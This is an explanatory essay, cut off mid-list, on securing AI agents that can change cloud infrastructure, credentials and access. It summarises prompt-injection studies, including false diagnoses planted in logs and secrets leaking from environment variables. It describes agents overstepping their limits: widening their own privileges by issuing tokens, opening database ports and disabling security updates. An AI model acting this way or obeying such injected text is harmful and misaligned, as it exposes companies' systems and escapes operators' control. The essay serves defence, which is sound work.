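# Security design for AI agents that can change infrastructure, credentials and access

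## What authority to change infrastructure is, and how it differs from read access

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools, such as those for searching files, querying a database or sending commands to another computer. Companies that run websites and internal networks have begun to use agents for some of the daily work of keeping those systems running. Some agents only look things up and report. Others have change authority, which is permission to create, alter or delete infrastructure, credentials or access rights. This includes adding a server, opening a port in a firewall, issuing a password or giving someone access to a database. An agent with change authority can cause an outage or let an intruder in, while the harm an agent with only read access can do is mostly limited to giving wrong answers or disclosing confidential information.

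### Agents and the systems they operate

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes the working cycle of an agent for Kubernetes, an open-source system that many companies use to run software across groups of servers. The agent receives a goal, reasons over its context (all the text it has to work from at that point), picks a tool and its arguments, reads the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. Each result is added to the context, so the text a tool returns can influence the agent's next choice. The agent picks its tools and arguments while it runs, whereas the author of an ordinary script chooses both beforehand.

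Agents increasingly use tools that make changes. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 public tools into perception tools, which fetch data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. All the tools follow the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used standard for offering tools to agents. Action tools' share of use, estimated from downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't show whether anyone called the tools afterwards, and most action tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files, so these figures don't measure how many agents can change a company's servers. They do suggest that read-only access is no longer the norm.

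NIST, the United States government's standards institute, made the same distinction when it asked the public for evidence on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covered only agents capable of "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excluded chatbots and retrieval systems that do not act autonomously. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, and that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

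Most of this infrastructure is in the cloud, meaning that a company rents servers, storage and networks from a provider and operates them by sending requests to the provider's interfaces. Engineers divide such a system into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane handles everyday requests. When a customer opens a shop's web page, it routes the request to a server, reads the price from a database and sends back the page. The control plane consists of the interfaces for configuring the system, such as those that create servers, set permissions and delete storage. Both terms come from network routers, where the control plane sets the routes for traffic and the data plane forwards each packet along them.

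Change authority is the power to write to the control plane. Neither write access nor access to the control plane is enough alone. A checkout program writes orders to a database but never touches the control plane, and an auditor's tool may be able to list every firewall rule in the control plane without being able to change any of them.

A cloud needs identities to decide who may do what. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so as "the unit of accountability". A principal may be a person, a program or an agent, and it proves its identity with a credential, which may be a password, a cryptographic key or a token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password). Standing credentials stay valid between tasks, while others expire within minutes or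 hours. A role is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator attaches to a principal. In Kubernetes, a role lists verbs, the kinds of object they apply to, and often the part of the cluster where they hold. A typical reading role permits only "get", "list" and "watch".

When a request arrives, the control plane checks the credential, looks up the principal's roles, and allows or refuses the request. It does not normally check whether the request makes sense. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a proposal for managing the changes that agents make, notes that authentication establishes who sent a request, but not whether anyone approved it.

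Many companies now seldom configure servers by hand and instead practise infrastructure as code. Engineers describe the servers, networks and permissions they want in text files, and a tool such as Terraform compares the files with what exists, lists the differences and applies them. If a file no longer mentions a database, the tool may mark it for deletion. The files live in a shared repository, where one engineer proposes an edit (a pull request) and another reviews it. In a variant called GitOps, software watches the repository and applies every accepted edit to the live system. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents make their changes this way where possible, because each change is then reviewed, recorded and reversible. Since accepted edits reach the live system, an agent that can accept its own edits has change authority even if it has never held a cloud credential.

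### Two agents and a slow website

Suppose a shop's checkout page normally loads in half a second but today takes four. The cause, which nobody knows yet, is a database query, added in this morning's release, that reads the entire table of past orders. Two agents are asked why the checkout is slow. The reading agent can fetch metrics (measurements such as processor load and response time) and logs (each program's record of its own activity). The changing agent can also resize servers, edit firewall rules and issue access tokens.

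Suppose first that both agents see busy servers and wrongly conclude that the servers are too small, when the cause is a slow query. The reading agent puts this conclusion in its report. An engineer might lose an hour or buy larger servers because of it, but a person has had the chance to check the query times and object. The changing agent resizes the servers itself. On many clouds, a server has to stop before it can change size, so customers in the middle of a payment lose their connection, and the query is still slow.

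The metrics are still bad, so the agent repeats its loop and next suspects the firewall between the servers and the database. To rule it out, the agent opens the database port to every address. The checkout remains slow, and the database is now exposed to the internet, though no attacker was involved. Podala Narasimha's threat model classes such cases as benign failure, and its list of threats includes a repair loop that repeatedly restarts or rescales a service.

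An agent may make a harmful change without misreading the evidence. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from four other countries, gives the example of an agent with the task of maximising uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require reboots. This agent would have read its goal accurately enough, but with only read access it could have done no more than suggest the change.

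Web servers commonly record parts of each visitor's request, including text that the visitor's own software supplies, so anyone who can reach the shop can put a sentence in its logs. An outsider could write that the remedy for a known fault is to allow remote logins from a certain address and issue a support token. This is prompt injection, in which an agent takes text in the material it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that it is hard to prevent because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

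If the reading agent follows the injected sentence, its report can mislead the engineer by recommending that remote login be opened to a stranger's address, but the engineer may question the recommendation. The changing agent opens the port and issues the token itself. David C measures the impact of an injection as the worst that could follow from giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. By that measure, an injection into the changing agent is far more serious, because its tools control the firewall and issue credentials, while the reading agent's tools return metrics and logs. *KedgeFlow* makes the same point about credentials. When an agent holds credentials for production changes, its own reasoning determines which changes go through, and injected text can redirect that reasoning.

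This pattern predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write statistics into its own directory, which also held the billing records. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler used its own authority to overwrite the file. Any colleague who can send requests to an agent that makes changes is in the same position as that user. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guide, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update on all machines and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and it does not check whether the requester could have deleted the logs directly.

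A thief who copies an agent's credential can use it without going through the agent. With the reading agent's key, he can study the shop's metrics and logs until the key expires or someone revokes it. With the changing agent's key, he can edit the firewall and issue himself new tokens, which he can keep using after staff revoke the stolen key. Rules in the agent's instructions, such as "never open the database port", don't stop him because his requests don't pass through the model. The Australian Signals Directorate makes this point about stolen agent identities in general, and adds that monitoring tuned to recognise normal behaviour misses such activity. It blames keys that stay the same for long periods, keys shared by several agents, and poor storage.

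### What sets a change apart

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into three kinds: unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and denial of use to people entitled to it. An agent with only read access mostly exposes a company to unauthorized release. It can also contribute slightly to denial of use if its heavy queries exhaust a quota, but it cannot modify information. The shop's agent, which can make changes, exposes the company to all three. Its mistakes cut customers off and altered the firewall, and the open port could let someone copy the database.

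A change also outlasts the session that made it. An agent that only reads leaves the shop's systems as they were, but a port opened by an agent that can make changes stays open after the agent finishes, and will still be open next month if nobody checks. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), a Microsoft engineer's analysis of agents that run in the cloud, lists this persistence as a separate risk category and gives the examples of a backdoor account and an edit to a configuration file that production systems depend on. In both cases the harm may come through another program or person long after the agent has stopped, which makes it harder to trace to the agent.

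One change can also affect many systems, because control-plane objects tend to govern many things at once. One firewall rule may cover every server in a group, and one role may belong to forty services. *KedgeFlow* mentions draining a cluster node, which takes a machine out of active service together with whatever runs on it, and changing a routing rule, which redirects traffic. Each is a single call. Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything that one wrong action or stolen credential can damage, and on the control plane even a short command can have a large blast radius.

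Some changes are easy to undo. A resized server can go back to its old size, though this causes another interruption. The port can be closed again, but closing it does not retrieve data that left the database while it was open. Deleting a database along with its backups cannot be undone, and neither can destroying the encryption key for an archive, which leaves the files in place but unreadable. Stein notes that agents in production have already deleted live databases, and attributes the harm to the tools those agents had, since a model's errors cause damage only through the tools it can call.

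An agent's power to widen its own authority is the hardest kind to reason about. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the difficulty with a question about an imaginary user: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access today, whether O'Hara may change who has access, whether O'Hara may change who may make that change, and so on.

Suppose an agent has no permission to delete a shop's database but can issue tokens for any principal. It issues one for the backup service, whose role includes deleting old databases, and presents that token. The control plane allows both calls, but together they give the agent a power that no administrator meant it to have. An agent may do this without malice, because it may treat a refusal as an obstacle to its goal. A list of permissions that includes editing roles, creating principals or issuing credentials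 therefore understates the agent's authority, which covers everything it could reach through any sequence of permitted steps.

The traditional remedy is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Finding out why the checkout page is slow requires only read access, so an agent asked only to do that should not be able to change the firewall.

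The rule is harder to apply when the agent's job is to fix a fault, because nobody knows which privileges are necessary until someone has found the cause, and the agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) contrasts this with scheduled jobs and deployment pipelines, which were given access to production systems because their behaviour is deterministic. The paper describes an agent's effective capability as the product of its tools and its reasoning ability, which makes the limits of its privileges harder to predict. If so, an agent with the same permissions could do more after a company switches it to a more capable model.

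### Authority that comes with the surroundings

So far the two agents have had exactly the permissions on their lists, but Goel's analysis covers permissions that no list shows. It describes an agent as a model, its tools, the environment where the tools run, and the authority available there. Problems arise when that authority exceeds what the task needs and spreads through the tools.

Goel's main term for this is ambient authority, which means the credentials, network access and execution rights that a program gets from the place where it runs. Suppose the shop's reading agent searches logs by running shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer directly. Its machine was once used for deployments, and a deployment key is still in the environment variables, the settings that every program on the machine inherits. The agent's role is defined as read-only, but any command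 it runs can read the deployment key and use it. The agent has this access even though nobody exploited a software flaw or decided to give it the key.

Privilege amplification occurs when an agent triggers a system that has stronger permissions than its own. Software teams use automated pipelines to test new code and install it on the live system, which requires strong credentials. An agent may run in a tightly restricted container with no production access and still be able to start a pipeline. If it can also write the script that the pipeline runs, it can use the pipeline's credentials. In Goel's illustration, an agent with seemingly harmless permission to "run tests" reads a pull request, follows malicious comments in the code, and triggers a deployment to production that nobody properly approved.

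Goel tested these risks on a small scale with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It had five tools: reading files, writing files, running shell commands, sending web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without a countermeasure and ten times with one. Without countermeasures, in 40% of runs the agent used the shell when file tools would have been enough, and in 90% it followed instructions planted in repository files. Secrets leaked from environment variables in every run, and from pipeline scripts in every run.

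Removing the secrets from the environment eliminated leaks in that scenario, and the agent still completed all its tasks. Checking pipeline scripts against a policy had the same result in its scenario. Withholding the shell also eliminated unsafe runs, though task success fell from 70% to 60%. Filtering the planted instructions out of the text still left half the runs unsafe and added about 3,200 seconds of running time.

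The tests used ten runs per condition, on one model that newer ones have since overtaken, in situations Goel constructed. Ten clean runs out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about one in four. Goel claims only that the risks can occur and that simple measures can help. The comparison between measures is still informative. Taking away a secret or a tool did more than trying to keep the agent from reading the wrong sentence, which fits what David C says about models and instructions.

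### Where the contrast weakens

An agent that can only read is safer than one that can make changes, but it can still leak data. Podala Narasimha, drawing on earlier work, holds that serious harm typically requires three properties in one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate outward or change something. The shop's reading agent has the first from its logs and may well have the second, since logs often contain customers' details. If it also has a tool that fetches web pages, an instruction planted in the logs can make it send those details out as part of a web address. The company cannot reverse such a disclosure, even though it could restore a deleted database from a backup.

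Read access can also give an agent the authority to make changes. If the data it can read include a password, key or token with that authority, the agent needs only a way to present the credential, such as a shell or a tool for web requests. If it has no such way, an attacker who induces it to reveal the credential can present it instead. For this reason, Podala Narasimha excludes stored secrets, tokens for service accounts (the identities under which programs run) and the objects that define permissions from even a read-only Kubernetes role. The role also excludes running commands inside a container. Ordinary logs are harder to exclude. One of Goel's examples is a pipeline that fails and prints its keys in the error message, the kind of text an agent investigating a fault would fetch.

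Authority to change infrastructure varies in how dangerous it is. Restarting a single test server requires such authority, yet most companies would rather let an agent do that than let another read every customer record. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide says that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. Those privileges are a better indication of risk than whether the access is labelled "read" or "change". Assessing what an agent can do requires looking at the permissions it has been granted, the credentials it can reach and the systems it can trigger.

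When an agent has found the slow query and knows a remedy, there are four main ways to carry it out. The agent can propose the change and a person or a fixed, reviewed script can execute it. The agent can execute the change itself under the access controls that already govern staff and programs. A broker, a separate service that alone has the power to make changes, can check each request and then execute it. Or the agent can act alone, within limits narrow enough that the company can undo whatever it does.

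## Keeping the control plane apart from the data plane

All four arrangements restrict who or what can reach the control plane, so they depend on keeping its interfaces separate from everyday traffic. Cloud providers built much of this separation long before agents existed, mainly to make their services reliable. Agents also need a separation between the instructions they follow and the material they read. This is harder to build, and no known method works in every setting.

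### From routers to clouds

In a router, the control plane writes the routes into a table, and the data plane only has to look up each packet's destination there. Engineers can therefore keep forwarding fast and simple and leave the complicated decisions to slower software. If that software crashes, the router can often keep forwarding packets using the last table.

Software-defined networking later moved the control plane out of individual devices and into a central controller, a program that computes the tables for many switches and sends them out. An operator can then reconfigure a whole network from one place. Anyone who breaks into the controller can do the same, so its interface needs more protection than the ports that carry traffic.

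Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides most of its services into a control plane and a data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines the data plane as the part that performs a service's main function. Putting a file into a storage bucket (a named container for files) is therefore a data-plane action, while creating the bucket is a control-plane action. To launch one server, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, connect a network and a disk, generate credentials and add firewall rules. This complexity makes it more likely to fail than the data plane.

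AWS's *Appendix A* explains what happens when the control plane of its permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), goes down. Nobody can create a role or change a password, but existing principals can still log in and IAM still checks their permissions. AWS's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* uses the term static stability for this ability to keep working without making changes while a dependency is down. It recommends having spare servers ready instead of launching them during an outage. An agent that can only respond to problems by launching or resizing servers depends on the control plane, which is less reliable than the data plane.

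Static stability creates a security risk. If the permission system keeps accepting existing credentials during a control-plane outage, it also accepts stolen ones, because deleting a key is a control-plane action. Emergency logins carry a similar risk. Creating an administrator during an outage may be impossible, so AWS recommends creating one in advance and locking its password and keys in a vault. This leaves a powerful standing credential, which security teams normally try to avoid. A company that follows this advice should make sure its agents cannot open the vault.

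The main security benefit of the separation is that a company can apply different rules to each plane:

- The planes can have separate endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests. The shop's checkout program needs the database's address, but has no use for the address of the interface that deletes databases.
- A firewall can let the web servers reach the database and block them from the administrative interface, which only a small management network can reach.
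- The checkout program can have an identity with data-plane permissions only. An intruder who takes it over could write false orders but could not delete the database.
- A shop may serve a million pages a day and change its configuration twenty times. It can afford to keep a full log of those twenty changes, in a place that neither the checkout program nor an agent can alter.

AWS's control-plane and data-plane labels don't always match how dangerous an action is. Describing a queue counts as a control-plane action, even though this changes nothing. One AWS service redirects a site's traffic from one copy of the site to another, and AWS offers that switch through the data plane so that it works in an emergency. An agent restricted to "data-plane access" could therefore still send every customer to a copy that isn't ready. A company should treat permission to use such a switch as authority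 to change infrastructure, whatever the provider calls it.

### Where the planes leak into each other

Credentials are data, so a data-plane request may be able to read one that carries the authority to make changes. Many companies keep passwords and keys in a secrets store, a service that provides them to programs on request. Because providing secrets is the store's main function, these requests are data-plane calls by AWS's definition. If the secret is an administrator's key, a single read gives the caller power over the control plane.

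According to AWS, STS, its service for issuing temporary credentials, is entirely in the data plane. Programs can therefore still get short-lived credentials when IAM's control plane is down. But an agent blocked from the control plane's addresses can also still request a more privileged role, so that role must be configured to refuse the request.

Credentials can also leak to an agent through the machine it runs on. Clouds commonly supply a server with credentials through a local address that programs on the machine can query, so that nobody has to store a key on its disk. This is an example of the ambient authority that Goel describes. An agent with a shell or a tool for fetching web pages may be able to reach the address. The company can block the agent's tools from reaching it, and give the machine a role without permission to make changes in case the block fails.

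Infrastructure as code can also let an agent with only data-plane permissions obtain passwords or disrupt infrastructure. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, which it compares with the engineers' files at the next run. The state file can contain a database's password in plain text, and teams often keep it in a storage bucket. AWS counts fetching a file from a bucket as a data-plane operation, so an agent with seemingly harmless permission to read all buckets may have access to the order database's password. Write access to the bucket is worse, because a damaged state file can lead Terraform to delete or rebuild resources the next time an engineer runs it. The state file needs its own bucket, which only Terraform's identity and a few engineers can open.

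### The permission system

IAM's control plane includes creating a role, attaching permissions to it, resetting a user's password, and changing which outside login service AWS trusts. These are the most sensitive actions in the cloud because every other restriction depends on them, and an agent that can take them can expand its own permissions. The separate identities for the two planes exist only as entries in the permission system, so anyone who can edit those entries can remove the separation.

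Changes to permissions can also make the log misleading about who did what. An agent that resets an engineer's password can log in as the engineer, and the log will then record the agent's actions under the engineer's name. If the agent changes which login service the system trusts, whoever runs the new service can log in as any user.

A company can also set limits on an agent in a system where the agent has no rights. Organizations, a separate AWS service, lets a company attach policies to whole accounts, for example to restrict the regions where anyone may create servers. IAM checks these policies whenever it decides whether to authorize a request. An agent with broad rights inside one account cannot lift the limits if it has no rights in Organizations.

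### Instructions and data in one stream

The separation works in the cloud because requests to delete a database and requests to read a row go to different addresses and need different permissions. A language model's input has no such division, and David C thinks this is why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for securing agents that keep running across many requests, also attributes the problem to instructions and data sharing one channel.

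Agents therefore need to separate instructions from data, and this division does not match the cloud's division between control plane and data plane. A control-plane call returns a server's name, but that name is data to the agent, and whoever named the server chose the words. The agent's own instructions may be in an ordinary file that a data-plane request can fetch. Limiting which interfaces an agent may call does not control whose words influence the calls it makes.

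Text written by outsiders ends up in the cloud provider's records as well as the shop's own logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives file names and request parameters as examples, and argues that any system in which a language model reads logs should treat those logs as untrusted input.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested how far this could mislead agents that run IT systems. They used AIOpsLab, a test suite that imitates a company's IT operations, with three applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site. They ran two agent designs on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each agent could read telemetry (logs, metrics and traces of requests through the system), run shell commands and submit a remedy. The simulated attacker had no login or inside knowledge and could only use the public site. The planted text was meant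 to make the agent choose one of three harmful remedies: adding an untrusted source of software, reverting to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and remedy five times.

Across the 180 trials, the agent's remedy matched the planted one 90% of the time on average. The rate was 82% with the more elaborate agent design and GPT-4.1, the stronger of the two models tested. Another model judged whether the remedies matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 cases they checked by hand. These rates measure how often the agent chose a bad remedy, not how often a real company would suffer a break-in. Much stronger models have since replaced both models tested.

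The planted text worked by offering a plausible but false explanation of a fault. Pasquini and colleagues also tried standard injection phrases, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions, in the setting where the agents had been easiest to mislead. None succeeded, and in about half of those runs the agent recognised an attack. A model trained to spot commands in its data can therefore still accept false evidence, which need not contain a command. The researchers also noticed that agents often added true details about the system to the false diagnosis, which makes the diagnosis more convincing to a person reviewing the proposal.

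Their defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text from the telemetry before the agent reads it. During set-up, a tool sends a harmless marker to every input it can find in the application and looks for where the marker appears in the telemetry. It then writes a template for each kind of entry, identifying the fields that outsiders can fill. When the agent later asks for logs, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused many errors.

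With the shield in place, none of the original attacks succeeded. On 12 ordinary troubleshooting tasks, run three times each, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the shield and 18 without it. The shield can miss an input that the set-up tool did not find, or an entry with no regular structure. It also does not cover a malicious tool or other poisoned material that reaches the agent by another route.

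It also assumes that outsiders' words do little to help find a fault. That is reasonable for a web server's log, but in a support ticket the sender's words are the request, and masking them would leave the agent with nothing to act on.

### Separate agents and fixed plans

A simple way to apply this separation to infrastructure is to use two agents with separate identities. One reads logs and tickets. Only the other is authorized to make changes, and it never sees a log or a ticket. Because their identities are separate, the control plane's log shows which agent made each call.

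Splitting the work also makes errors easier to find. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that divides diagnosis into four logged stages, so engineers can see which stage failed and rerun the work from there with a fix.

Giving separate identities to the agent that reads data and the agent that makes changes is not enough if the first sends the second a written report. Pasquini and colleagues describe operations in which a diagnosing agent may pass its findings to another agent that carries out the repair. A remedy planted by an attacker would reach the second agent with those findings, from a source it has been told to trust.

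Researchers have worked on this problem since 2023, when the software developer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern. In this pattern, a privileged model works only from trusted instructions and calls the tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, enforces the same division in software. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes it as a privileged model and a quarantined model, with a custom interpreter that enforces policies. CaMeL works out the sequence of steps from the trusted request alone and tags each value with information about its source. Text in a ticket can then supply a value for a step but cannot add a step.

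Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) catalogue this and related designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They write that the patterns "constrain the actions of agents to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). An agent built this way can do less, but they consider the security worth the loss.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that keeping the planner away from untrusted text has since become common. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a version in which a trusted planner fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a monitor observes the calls the agent then makes. The alternative is to mark untrusted text or train the model to ignore commands in it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*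 (2026) classes these methods as heuristic, meaning that they may make an injection less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that it fails.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and Gordon (2026) define a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label for its source and every step of a program passes the labels on. They prove a form of noninterference, which roughly means that changing untrusted inputs cannot change results labelled as trusted. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off. Switching those checks on halved CaMeL's usefulness.

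Bank transfers suit this approach because the steps are known in advance. The steps for finding out why a checkout page is slow are not, because what to check next depends on what each log entry shows. Pasquini and colleagues raise this objection to defences that rely on an expected course of action, which they say are hard to apply to open-ended work such as incident response. Dividing the job solves part of the problem. A reading agent can investigate freely because it cannot change anything, and the fixed plan only has to cover the repair.

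### Typed fields and a gate outside the model

For the repair, the reader can fill in a form instead of writing a report. Each field has a type, such as a number, an address range or a choice from a list, and an ordinary program rejects anything that does not fit. Jing uses such requests, each with an operation from a fixed vocabulary, full file paths and typed arguments, so the checking program never has to interpret a free-form command. In tests on 313 cases, Jing's complete system cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7% and wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. A large part of the improvement came from another of its controls, restrictions enforced by the operating system.

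Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, arrives at a similar design from a different problem. Companies want to keep adjusting an agent's instructions and tone, which Xi calls its persona, while auditors want a stable record of what the agent does. In a language model both the persona and the steps of a task are text, so a supervising program cannot reliably tell an edit to the tone from an edit that alters the work. Xi argues that any system meeting both demands needs three things:

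- typed change objects, which declare what kind of change someone is making;
- a gate outside the model's context, because injected text can override a rule that is itself only text in the context;
- a stable identity to which the audit record attaches, whatever happens to the persona.

In Xi's design, the conversational side of the agent can start work only through a work order. A gate checks the order's format and blocks any other route. Xi built this for a pilot at a financial firm and repeated the test with coding agents on five models. In 25 rounds, changing the persona never altered the sequence of steps or the gate's decisions. When Xi deliberately connected the persona to the steps, the sequence changed in all 25.

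The first result mostly confirms that the code had no path from persona to steps, as Xi acknowledges. An earlier version of the pilot is more instructive. Its persona had no effect on the governed work either, but only because nobody had happened to connect the two, and a later edit could have done so unnoticed. The gate's checks took less than 0.2% of the running time, excluding the wait for human approval. Xi, the sole author, presents the design as a way to govern agents that change over time, not as a security architecture.

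### A ticket that asks for an open port

Suppose the shop receives a support ticket from someone who says he works for its delivery partner and cannot reach the order database. He asks the shop to open the database's port to all addresses for the rest of the day. An agent that both reads tickets and controls the firewall might open the port.

With two agents, the reader turns the ticket into a form and the changer receives only the form.

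| Field | Value taken from the ticket | What the form accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | open port | one of five listed operations |
| Servers | order-database | a server group that exists |
| Port | 5432 | a whole number from 1 to 65535 |
| Source addresses | 0.0.0.0/0 | an address range in standard notation |
| Closes at | 18:00 today | a time within the next seven days |

However the ticket affects the reader's reasoning, the form passes only five short values to the changer. If the ticket also asked for an administrator's token, or claimed that the security team had waived the usual rules, the form would have no field for either. A command pasted into the address field would fail because it is not an address range. A request to delete the firewall would fail because deletion is not one of the five operations.

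All five values in the table are valid, though, and 0.0.0.0/0 means every IPv4 address. If the changer applies the values in the form, it opens the order database to the whole internet. The company can add a rule that limits the size of the address range for database ports. Banning only 0.0.0.0/0 would not be enough, since a range that covers half the internet is also valid.

A second ticket might then ask for a range of only eight addresses, which passes. The addresses alone don't show whether they belong to the delivery partner or to a stranger. *SPA* describes the same gap in payments, where an agent follows the user's intended steps exactly but sends the money to an account number that an attacker supplied. The attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction. Xi likewise lists deception through a permitted work order as a risk that remains even when the gate works as intended.

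*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* tests an agent by comparing it with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. If the plan is to open the port for the addresses in the ticket, the reference agent also opens it for the stranger. The fault is in letting the ticket supply the address, and using a model that resisted every injection would not fix it.

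The company could let the ticket name the partner and have the changer take the address from the company's register of partners. Someone writing a ticket could then choose among known partners but could not introduce a new address. A system that labels each value with its source, as CaMeL does, can enforce this rule automatically. Legitimate requests will sometimes fail, because a partner that has just moved offices would naturally report its new address in a ticket. The drop in completed banking tasks under CaMeL's policy checks may have a similar cause.

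Even an address from the register doesn't show that the partner should have access to the database. The partner may need only a daily list of deliveries, which the shop could send without granting any access. A broker can repeat the checks on each value just before execution, but someone who knows the business has to decide whether the request makes sense.

### Settings that the agent cannot edit

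These controls fail if the agent can rewrite them. The agent's settings, memory and list of tools, and the policy that the gate applies, all influence later calls, so an agent that can edit them can indirectly widen its authority. Xi lets staff change the instructions and tone freely, but requires an approval process for changes to the agent's identity, role and list of permitted procedures. Someone who tampers with the tone can then affect how the agent phrases a request, but cannot add a permitted procedure.

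Jing keeps the policy file, the gate's code and the record of decisions where the agent cannot write to them. Before testing, Jing also computed digests of the code and the policy and stored them out of the agent's reach. A digest is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This separation is harder to arrange for an agent with change authority, because the agent may administer the servers that hold its own configuration. It is safer to keep these files in a separate account where the agent has no rights, and to have a person review each edit.

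Tools need the same care. *SPA* notes that a planner normally reads the names and descriptions of its tools before it reads any tool's output, so a malicious description can mislead the planner even if it never reads a log or ticket. A company can approve a fixed version of each tool and its description, and refuse updates until someone reviews them.

Memory is harder to handle because it is useful only if the agent can add to it. One of the two agent designs that Pasquini and colleagues tested uses its past failures to choose later actions. If such an agent saved a false diagnosis from a planted log entry, it could repeat the mistake after the entry was gone. Notes from logs or tickets should therefore stay with the reading agent, marked with their source, and reach the changer only through the same typed fields as everything else.

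The model can change without any action by the company. Xi reports that on 10 September 2026 a provider retired the model behind one of the names used in the tests and redirected requests under that name to a successor. The caller saw no sign of the switch. Xi suggests recording the identifier of the model that actually served each run, so that an auditor can later tell which model made a change.

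## Agents that propose changes and leave execution to people or fixed scripts

The most cautious of the four arrangements gives the agent no authority to change production. The agent investigates and proposes a remedy, and then a person or a script that engineers wrote and tested beforehand carries it out.

An agent's flexible reasoning is useful for diagnosing a fault, where a wrong guess does little harm unless someone acts on it, but changes to a live system need to be predictable. Engineers can read a script's code, test its branches and expect the same result from the same input. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* points out that an agent may act differently when it receives the same incident twice, because the model's output is partly random, its context differs slightly, or the provider has updated the model. Passing a test is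 therefore weaker evidence of future behavior for an agent than for a script.

Withholding execution from the agent also limits the harm from stolen credentials and injected instructions. This adds some delay, but the company still saves the hours an engineer would have spent finding the slow query.

### Pull requests and plans

If a company manages its infrastructure as code, the agent can propose a change as a pull request, which goes through the same automated checks and engineer's review as any other. The agent needs permission to propose edits but not to accept them.

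*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined 231,151 pull requests by agents and people. About one in six (38,262) closed without merging. Pull requests close for many reasons, so this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous changes reviewers caught.

The edited files don't show everything that will happen. A one-line edit that turns on encryption for an existing database can make Terraform destroy the database and create an empty one in its place. Terraform therefore has a `plan` command, which lists what it would create, change and destroy, and a separate `apply` command, which carries out those changes.

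Terraform lets an engineer save a plan, review it and apply exactly that plan later. It refuses a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made. This gives some protection against drift, a change in state between approval and execution. The check doesn't detect changes that someone made by hand and Terraform never recorded. Without a saved plan, `apply` makes a new one and waits for a "yes", unless the command includes an option that approves the plan automatically.

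Suppose the shop's agent misdiagnoses the slow checkout as a firewall problem and proposes an edit to the database rule. The plan would show the rule's source addresses changing from the shop's internal range to 0.0.0.0/0. An engineer who reads that line can stop the change before anyone outside can reach the database.

A plan is also a better automatic test than a security scanner, which looks for known bad patterns in the files. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined Terraform repairs that language models wrote in response to scanner warnings. Of these repairs, 83.3% removed the warning, but only 39.6% produced a successful plan. One scanner check looked only at where a piece of text stood in a file, not at which permissions the file granted. *TerraProbe* recommends comparing the plans before and after the repair, and having a person review how any change to permissions affects security.

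### Microsoft's hand-over from agents to playbooks

When the same faults recur every week, waiting for a person each time is slow, so a company can use playbooks instead. These are fixed, reviewed scripts that each carry out one kind of operation in a set order. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, by six Microsoft engineers, describes a system for operating a cloud provider's network in which agents diagnose faults and playbooks make the changes.

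Suppose an agent in this system is investigating a router that drops packets. Each request it sends carries a compound identity with three parts:

- a token from the engineer who started the agent or delegated the work to it;
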